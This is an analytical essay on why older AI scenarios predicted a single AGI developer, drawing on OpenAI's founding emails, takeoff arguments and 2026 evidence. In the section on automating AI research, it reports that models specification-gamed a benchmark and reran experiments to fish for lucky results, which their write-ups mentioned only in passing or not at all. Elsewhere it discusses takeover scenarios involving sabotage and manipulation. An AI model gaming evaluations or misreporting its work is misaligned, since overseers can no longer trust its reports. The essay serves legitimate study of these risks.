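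People also assumed, in later years, that the current state of the field would last. *AI 2027* kept a clear leader because there seemed to be one in early 2024. In January 2018, when DeepMind looked far ahead, Elon Musk told OpenAI's other founders that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI (2024) published both emails while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had good reason to choose messages that made him look wrong. His forecasts were also conditional, and OpenAI did go on to raise far more money. Even so, he thought only an extraordinary effort could overcome Google's lead, and OpenAI was ahead within about four years.

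### Ideas before computers

If advanced AI is missing only a few deep insights, a handful of clever people could supply them. Others besides Yudkowsky thought ideas mattered more than hardware. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a February 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He wrote that top people produced such ideas, while large computer clusters played "a less important role".

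By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He explained that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university group could compete with Google. Several research groups had since found ways to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, which could then be 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in a similar time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown 10 to 100 times, and he now credited 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly.

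Sutskever helped build AlexNet, which owed much of its success to graphics chips. If he still thought four years later that ideas mattered more than computing clusters, Yudkowsky's similar view in 2008 was an understandable mistake. Hanson avoided that mistake by looking at the history of AI, where old methods had often started to work once hardware became cheap.

Recognizing the importance of computing power did not lead people to expect many developers, however. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He thought AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. Musk compared OpenAI's resources with Google's and feared that Google would win. The belief that AGI depended on insight explains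 why writers imagined a small builder, but people who thought it depended on computing power could just as easily imagine a single giant one. To expect a close race, a writer also had to foresee that chipmakers would sell to all the competitors and that investors would back several of them.

### The atomic bomb as a model

Writers who expected a large project often had the Manhattan Project in mind. A reader in Grace's 2014 discussion called it "our canonical example" of a decisive strategic advantage. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Musk whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", the idea that became OpenAI. Two years later Greg Brockman, another founder, sketched a path for OpenAI from non-profit to company to "government project", and put question marks for the date of the last step. Aschenbrenner made a government project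 one of his main predictions in 2024.

People who model AI on the atomic bomb tend to picture a secret state project and a sudden change in world power. An unfinished bomb had no military use, and no company could have financed the research by selling inferior early versions. Only governments would buy a bomb, and they had strong reasons to keep the work secret. Language models, however, became useful gradually, and companies sold one version after another to the public.

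In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence first. They point out that the argument works only if superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons in being a single development that quickly and dramatically shifts the balance of power. If capabilities improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. If AI instead spread through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that led its development might gain no decisive military advantage.

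Even the bomb had a single builder only briefly, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Grace also noted that the United States was a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it would have struggled to use the bomb to take over. The reader who had called the Manhattan Project the canonical example also cited the Spanish in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology conquered two empires. Others replied that the Spanish won largely because of disease and their many local allies.

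These examples come from looking for cases where a technological lead let one group conquer others. Christiano instead asked how new technologies usually spread, and he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception unless its capabilities changed very quickly. His starting point better described the years up to 2026 because it drew on many technologies rather than a few dramatic ones.

It is harder to say how many single-builder scenarios the bomb inspired. Yudkowsky expected governments to achieve very little, so the Manhattan Project had almost no influence on his basement team scenario. The Omegas don't fit the comparison either, because they are hiding from governments. The comparison mainly explains why writers expected a state project, and some of them may have reached that conclusion on other grounds and then used the bomb to illustrate it.

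### AI that pays before it is finished

Hanson and Drexler pictured developers with customers. Most of the others did not, or gave customers to only one developer. Tegmark described in detail how the Omegas would earn their first million dollars a day, but nobody else in his story makes money from comparable AI. In Grace's discussion, a reader compared a superintelligence to a large island with extensive internal trade hidden from the outside economy. In that picture, an AI gains many abilities without selling anything.

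OpenAI's founders made a similar mistake at first. Their founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. OpenAI's later, undated *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to see the arrival of AGI as a discontinuous moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

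That admission helps explain the mistake, because someone who expects AI to solve only toy problems until shortly before AGI has no reason to expect an industry. Few customers pay for toy problems. Sutskever still thought partly in these terms in July 2017, when he wrote that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, an overnight experiment might offer "an actual chance of waking up to AGI".

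Yet the founders already had evidence that companies valued AI that was far short of AGI. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what researchers were being offered elsewhere. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, Google was paying another $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, and Apple was offering $550,000 plus stock. Some of these figures were second-hand, but at least three rich companies were clearly bidding for the same small group of people. Musk replied that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind", and did not mention Facebook or Apple.

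One company can still dominate a market with paying customers, as Google does in internet search, the business that made it rich. Hanson came closer than most to predicting the many-company race because he considered both paying customers and shared methods, which help rivals keep up.

### Simple stories and vivid ones

A writer who adds six rival laboratories to a story has to decide what each does in every chapter. Authors rarely admit that this mattered, but Lifland did in his remark about the rewriting that *AI 2027* would have needed.

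Analysts also simplify to test their arguments. Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence as their subject because it offered "the clearest case" of a decisive military advantage, and they acknowledged that less extreme forms of AI might not give one. This is a sensible method, but it naturally leads an author to focus on dominance. They also treat states as the competitors, which puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same side.

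A scenario can be simple and still have more than one builder, though. Kokotajlo's 2021 short story had four large developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race with any number of teams, but it still has one winner because they assumed that the first powerful AI would end the race. In such cases, the belief about takeoff matters more than the number of developers in the scenario.

Readers' memories may also exaggerate how common the mistake was. The conference participants surveyed in 2011 favoured large organisations over small teams, and Yudkowsky himself had planned an open industry in 2000, but these examples are less memorable than the image of a brain in a box in a basement. The impression that the structure was often misjudged comes largely from famous texts. Testing it fairly would require counting how many authors in a representative sample of old writing about AI expected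 a single builder.

Evidence from the time supports this impression, however. In private emails in 2015, OpenAI's founders took the danger of a single winner seriously. The parties to a lawsuit influenced which emails became public, but the founders wrote them years before anyone looked back on the old scenarios.

### Did the warnings change the outcome?

A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam on the main road, enough drivers may take another route to prevent it. The warnings about a single AI developer worked this way only if people believed them, acted on them, and so prevented an outcome that would otherwise have happened.

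The evidence that people acted on this fear is strong. In his May 2015 email, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and complained of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. That April he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and that no one company or person should control it, and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

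Musk told a more personal version in court in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His role looks less central in the emails. In the earliest one, Altman proposes the project and Musk answers only that it is "probably worth a conversation". The court never settled whose account of OpenAI's early years was right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

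The founders may have misjudged DeepMind. The Decoder reported that Nando de Freitas, who worked there under its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about it "absolute rubbish". He said that he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. Even if the founders' fear of DeepMind was unfounded, it could still have led them to start a rival company.

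OpenAI's public founding statement names no rival. Three days before the launch, Musk drafted a sentence about ensuring that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman wrote a version that said AI should not "be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published text says only that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Anyone who read the statement alone would miss how much the founders had been thinking about Google.

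At first, the founders did not necessarily want many developers. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide when its proper use was unclear. This was still a plan for a single builder, but with different people in charge. By March 2016 Brockman was closer to wanting a balance of power. He proposed telling *Wired* magazine that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

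OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" and warns that the last stage of development could become a race with too little time for safety. It also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project with similar values, and help it, if that project comes close to AGI first. But the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any influence, which is a reason to join the race it warns about. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warns of power in the hands of "a small handful of companies", which include OpenAI. He expects periods of collaboration with other AGI projects but does not repeat the promise to stop competing.

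The founders' fear may have come from the old scenarios or simply from distrust of Google. Their emails show that they knew the arguments about takeoff. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk an essay arguing that open publication could be dangerous if takeoff was fast. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funded. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky, the best-known author of the basement scenario, helped bring about two of the large competitors that his scenario left out.

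### The companies that followed

The fear that one person would control AGI soon divided OpenAI. In September 2017, during negotiations over turning it into a company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure that allowed Musk to become a dictator. Musk stopped the talks within minutes and left the following February, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

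Anthropic's founders had different reasons for leaving OpenAI. Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). The Decoder's timeline traces the split to disagreements over caution and growth, lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and disputes about control and recognition. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* adds that the founders believed powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded developers reached the frontier. None of these accounts makes fear of a single dominant company the main motive, but all are secondhand, and some of the founders' reasons may have been private.

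Musk's motives for starting xAI in 2023 are harder to separate. Pastis (2023) reported in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* that the company's stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Hagy (2023) wrote in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that Musk and Altman were racing each other because both thought uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity. OpenAI's lawyer later told the jury that Musk's lawsuit was "sour grapes" from the owner of a rival. Fear and rivalry both seem plausible motives, and either would have been enough for Musk to start the company.

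In July 2026 Musk said that creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split, had sped up the race instead of slowing it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk is not a neutral source, but the broad sequence is right. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three developers within a month of the front in late 2026, and if neither existed and nothing else changed, Google would be the only one.

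Without OpenAI, the researchers who joined it would have worked somewhere else, and Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already investing in AI. Google published the transformer in 2017 for anyone to use. China also had its own reasons to compete long before ChatGPT. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about the country's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Commercial money also kept OpenAI in the race. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, partly to attract developers to Microsoft's cloud service. By January 2018 Brockman was reporting some appetite among funders for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Musk had given about $38 million in total, which would have paid for less than nine hours of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. *Could anything but profit steer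 AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) observes that both sides at the trial agreed that building AI took enormous amounts of money.

Fear of Google was therefore a major cause of OpenAI's founding, and it probably changed which companies lead the field and how soon they began selling chatbots. It is much less clear that this fear turned a one-company field into a competitive one. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept its lead for longer, but other companies had the motive, the money and the published methods to follow.

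This explanation doesn't excuse most of the scenarios either. OpenAI's founders set out to stop a large, well-known company. No basement team, hidden group like the Omegas or government project was close to AGI in 2015, so the founders did not forestall one. At most, the warnings kept a forecast that Google would win from coming true, and few of the older scenarios had made that forecast.

### Which mistakes could writers have avoided?

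The table ranks the explanations from the best supported to the weakest.

| Explanation | What it explains best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of money from AI short of AGI | Missing rivals and customers | Some profitable industries have one dominant company |
| Belief in insight over computing power | The small team | Believers in computing power also expected one winner |
| Extending the present | Incompatible designs; lasting leads | Hanson saw the same field and disagreed |
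| Warnings that changed the outcome | OpenAI's founding and its offshoots | Rivals had commercial reasons to enter anyway |
| The atomic bomb as model | State projects and sudden dominance | Does not fit the basement team or the Omegas |
| The demands of a story or model | One leader in *AI 2027* | Few authors have said it influenced them |
| Selective memory | Why the mistake seems universal | Does not explain why anyone made it |

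The neglect of money is listed first because it best separates the writers who predicted the competitive structure well from those who did not. Hanson and Drexler took customers into account, and OpenAI has said it changed its mind about a closely related question, whether useful systems would come before AGI.

Assuming a single builder was also the easiest mistake to avoid. By December 2015, a magazine reader could learn that at least four large companies were doing AI research and often publishing it. A writer who knew this and still imagined a single builder needed to explain what would stop the other companies from copying its results. Musk had even better information, because Brockman had told him that investors were eager to supply OpenAI with far greater resources. Eleven months later, Musk put OpenAI's chances at zero without them.

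The importance of computing power was harder to foresee, and Sutskever's emails suggest that even a leading researcher could reasonably have missed it until about 2017. Yudkowsky could still have relied less on his hardware estimate, which he called very rough. We can't fairly expect anyone in 2014 to have predicted that three companies would be within a month of one another, or that Chinese developers would give strong models away.

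Writers could, however, have considered more carefully how people who believed the scenarios would act. If the first AGI brings control of the world, anyone rich enough to compete has a strong reason to enter, especially if they distrust whoever is ahead. Altman and Musk entered because they distrusted Google, and Sutskever and Brockman then refused to trust Musk. In the 2013 race model, enmity between teams affects how much risk they take, but the number of teams is fixed. If enmity and the size of the prize had also determined how many teams joined, the model would have suggested a more crowded race.

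## Could a single leader still emerge?

In many of the older scenarios, the single winner emerges at takeoff, so a defender can argue that the crowded field of 2026 has not refuted them. This argument fits Bostrom's view well, since he expected several well-funded projects before takeoff. Yudkowsky's basement team is much harder to defend this way, because large companies have come much closer to general AI than any small team has. A defender would have to suppose that today's language models are a dead end and that another kind of AI will take off instead.

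If a single winner at takeoff is compatible with any number of developers beforehand, the years up to 2026 aren't evidence for a single winner either. Defending that outcome still requires a reason why closely matched developers would stop being closely matched.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a takeoff spread across many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a chance of 30 percent or more that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

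He guessed that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years a single country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If events run 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months.

No country ever got thirty years ahead of its main rivals, so Kokotajlo also had to explain how an AI project could. He argued that a leading project can extend its lead by keeping some of its discoveries private while using everything the others publish, even if it invents more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year, the runner-up makes 10, eight smaller projects make 5 each, and everyone publishes half. All ten projects can then use the 31 discoveries published each year. The leader also has 6 private discoveries and the runner-up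 has 5, so the leader's advantage over the runner-up grows by one discovery a year, although the leader makes less than a fifth of all discoveries.

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little during takeoff, because people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. He also thought the leader would not need customers. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company covered the losses. He imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet", live on huge investments or government money, and hoard what they learned.

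In his example, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales reduce the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at the speeds he assumed, they equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead equals the 30 years his argument needs only if events move at least 60 times as fast as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged a more serious mistake. While writing the improved version he had promised readers, he concluded that the argument supported nearly the opposite view. He now saw "a strong automatic force" that makes a decisive advantage unlikely when a takeoff is spread across many projects.

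Suppose a follower is a year of work behind, and then everyone starts working ten times as fast. The follower needs only about five weeks to reach the leader's present position. The lead still equals one year of progress at the old pace, but the essay's method would have counted it as ten. Kokotajlo had started from a one-year gap, which he thought normal for technology projects, and assumed that much of that gap would remain after progress sped up.

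Readers also pointed out that in an economy growing that fast, a project that sells nothing soon becomes poor compared with rivals that sell their inventions and reinvest the proceeds. Kokotajlo largely accepted this and suggested that a government might solve the problem by taxing the whole economy to fund one secretive project. He still thought a slow takeoff could produce a single winner, but he no longer trusted the argument in the essay that had made this look fairly likely.

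### When only the leader speeds up

The automatic force depends on followers speeding up at the same time as the leader. They do if the leader sells the AI that does the research, but they may not if the leader keeps it to itself.

Suppose one company is three weeks ahead of another when it builds an AI that triples the pace of its research. If it sells the AI to everyone at once, the follower can make up the three weeks' work in one week. If it keeps the AI to itself, the follower needs three weeks to build its own, while the leader does nine weeks' work. Both then move at triple speed, with the follower nine weeks' work behind.

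Secrecy has tripled the difference in ability, but the follower is still only three weeks behind. With an AI that made research 30 times faster, the same three weeks would equal 90 weeks of ordinary progress, which might matter a great deal. To make a short lead last, the leader therefore needs either a very large speed-up or a way to use its temporary advantage to hold the others back, such as buying up chips or sabotaging their work.

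Computing power limits how large the speed-up can be. An AI doing research may think of experiments faster than the available chips can run them. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for results, even an infinitely fast thinker can only double the project's pace. Training a new model also takes time. If each run lasts three months, a follower three weeks behind can start its own run before the leader's is a quarter complete.

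Rivals may also get the leader's secrets. A company that stops selling its best model shuts off distillation, since rivals can't train on answers they never see. Departing staff may also reveal less if the company's AI can describe the research in more detail than they can. But a thief who copies the model's weights gets the AI researcher itself. If the thief has enough chips to run it at a similar scale, the lead shrinks to the time the theft took. Kokotajlo's readers disagreed about theft of code. One doubted that a follower could learn to use it well within a few months, while another expected AI to speed up that learning too.

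A leader that wants to disable a rival through sabotage must succeed before the rival catches up and secures its computers. If the rival is three weeks behind and needs two more weeks to protect itself, the leader has five weeks. It would have less time if the rival started on its defences early, and sabotage would be harder if several rivals worked together.

### Can AI do AI research yet?

AI already does much of the programming. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the vast majority of the people he met at frontier companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI, and increasingly had it write the tests and check the code too. He concluded that AI could now automate a major part of AI research and speed up everyone who does it.

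Both leading American AI companies say their models can do some of the work of developing AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol handled the later stage of Luna's training by itself, from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that Claude could do the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It added that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

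These are companies' accounts of their own products, and some of the figures are poor measures of the pace of discovery. For instance, the amount of text that OpenAI's models produce per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but a researcher can generate twice as much text without learning twice as much.

Outside tests give a more mixed picture. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models for the nonprofit METR and found that the models' AI research abilities were also getting harder to measure. In a smaller test, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models had to train an image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy on a single graphics chip as quickly as possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the best existing method, but it also exploited the wording of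 the task. The task had a precise goal that a computer could check, which makes it much easier to automate than open-ended research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, which gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and asked them to invent a new method for the later stage of training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method or had internet access during the test.

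On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for this and removed the effect of repeated runs. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A company that used these models as researchers would have to check everything they reported, which would take some of the time they saved.

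Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, so their results tested whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method that it based on a partial reconstruction of the human one without giving credit. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the human method, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main innovation. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

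These test results are good evidence that the public models of mid-2026 could not run AI research alone. They are weaker evidence about work inside a company, where experienced researchers choose the problems and an experiment can cost far more than a few thousand dollars. A company could also gain a lead without full automation. But nothing in the tests suggests that one company has a research AI its rivals lack, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in much the same way.

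### The models that nobody outside can test

Those tests all used models available to outsiders. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described to her models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

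Mills's sources are anonymous and some want development to stop, but there is public evidence that the models are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Public rankings depend on both how good a company's AI is and how soon the company releases it. Suppose one company finishes a model in June and tests it until December, while another finishes an equally good model in November and releases it in December. The two companies would look tied, although the first was five months ahead. If the first had waited until January, it would have looked like the follower. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 by seven months, so delays this long do occur.

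Public rankings could now become a less accurate guide to which company leads. Mills reports a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about reserving future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security. A company that withholds models out of caution might fall below less careful competitors in the rankings while extending its real lead.

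Keeping the best models inside would also bring the field closer to the one Kokotajlo imagined in 2019, in which the leaders go quiet. Rivals could no longer study the leaders' products or train on their answers. The leaders could still earn money through an option Mills describes, selling products for business, science and mathematics while keeping the underlying model in the company. That would remove much of the financial pressure that Kokotajlo's readers had pointed out.

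Even so, Mills's report is about two companies. If both have far stronger internal models, the gap between them and everyone else may be wider than the rankings show, but there is no reason to think that either is far ahead of the other. The report also does not establish how Google's internal models compare.

### A new kind of AI from a small team

A single leader might also come from outside today's leading companies. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, eventually will. He guesses this will take 5 to 25 years from 2025.

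Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The instructions for building one have to fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that this core is mostly a learning method in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

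He expects this core to need "frighteningly little" computing power. One gaming graphics chip might be enough to train an AI of human ability from scratch, using about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the computation that leading language models required in 2022. At a price one commenter gave in 2025, that much computation would cost roughly $13,000.

Byrnes also thinks that most of the research on a brain-like AI would come before it did anything impressive. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to develop its own understanding, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Once such an AI could do something that language models can't, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*. This stage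 might last two years at most, and possibly less than a week if a single training run took the AI from below language models to superintelligence. The developers would have little reason to sell an early version, because they wouldn't need money for chips and could spend the time improving it.

Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known, and he complains that the researchers looking for it publish their work openly. Cheap training and open publication usually produce many builders, which is in some tension with a single winner. He thinks one AI could win anyway, because the first to become superintelligent could seize many unused opportunities, from poorly secured computers to easily manipulated people, before the next one arrived. His case for a single winner depends much more on the speed of the last stage than on secrecy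 or a lack of competitors.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying under the essay, expected a slower process with larger companies in front. He argued that a weaker, less efficient version of the new method should come first, and that people would combine it with language models. To match top experts, this version might need 1,000 times the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. That would cost about $200 million at the commenter's price, far more than a team in a basement could afford. Greenblatt thought someone with a large cluster would use the method to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

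He also doubted that a simple core would be quick to develop. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that reaching today's models still took many years of work. He read the AlphaZero example differently too, estimating that the program needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers might discover perhaps 20 separate improvements and pass through many intermediate levels on the way. A third replied that a person who takes a steam engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepted that early versions might be useful for something, but insisted that they would not outdo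 language models until the work was almost complete.

To explain how a simple idea could stay hidden despite huge rewards for finding it, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. In 2026, a large company's unreleased language model proved it. There could still be a simple core of intelligence waiting to be found, but the proof makes it more likely that a leading company with a very capable AI will find it. Byrnes had considered that possibility and disagreed, because he expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming tools. The proof is strong evidence that they can be much more, at least in mathematics.

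### One project by decision

Governments could also create a single leader by merging competing projects. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considers it very unclear whether this would be wise but leans against a merger, mainly because of the power it would give to one project.

The case for merging Western companies is that companies in a race may neglect safety. A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat, and it could pool chips to increase its lead over China, which might let it slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond with its own merger. If it did, the West's lead might not grow, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause.

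It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. Forethought thinks governments could instead require strong security at several companies.

It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies try to sell good products to as many people as possible, and each has experts who can expose wrongdoing at the others. A single project would have less reason to share its best AI and would probably work very closely with the government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but Forethought doubts that these would hold once the project became extremely powerful.

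Forethought also rejects the claim that one project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs $10 billion and brings in $25 billion, two companies can each pay the full cost, take half the revenue and make a profit. If it brings in only $15 billion, only one company can profit. The example favors the second company by assuming that total revenue stays the same when two companies compete, since competition usually lowers prices and therefore total revenue.

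A government could also limit a leader without merging companies. Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap public access to models almost as good as the best, and a rule that the leader must sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods). If training computation grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its effect by six, effective computation grows tenfold in about nine months. The rule would then allow a longer lead than any of the three leading companies seems to have now. During a takeoff ten times as fast, the same tenfold difference would be a lead of less than a month, although the gap in ability would be just as large.

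### What would count as evidence

A single strong release would prove little, because first place has changed hands so often. The table lists developments that would be more informative.

| What to watch | For a single leader | Against a single leader |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | One company stays first for a year and its lead grows | Companies keep trading first place within weeks |
| Internal models | One company's unreleased model passes a hard test many months before its rivals' | Several companies pass the same test at about the same time |
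| AI research | One company's AI invents methods as good as the best human ones and rivals can't match it | Several companies automate research within weeks of one another |
| Access | The leader keeps its research AI and followers slow down | The leader sells it, or followers keep pace without it |
| New kinds of AI | A small team's cheap system overtakes large language models within months | Large companies find or copy the method early |
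| Policy | A government merges the leading projects or pools their chips | Companies keep separate staff, chips and models |

In late 2026, the public models and government policy point towards several leaders, as does the evidence on AI research, though less firmly. But access has begun to become more concentrated, because the strongest known models are no longer on sale.

Public rankings may be among the last places where a decisive lead appears. If a new model suddenly sped up a company's research, the company would have good reasons to keep that model to itself, and its products might look ordinary for months. The dates on which different companies' internal models pass the same tests would be much better evidence. To compare those dates, an evaluator would need access to several companies at once, including any that had decided to release nothing.
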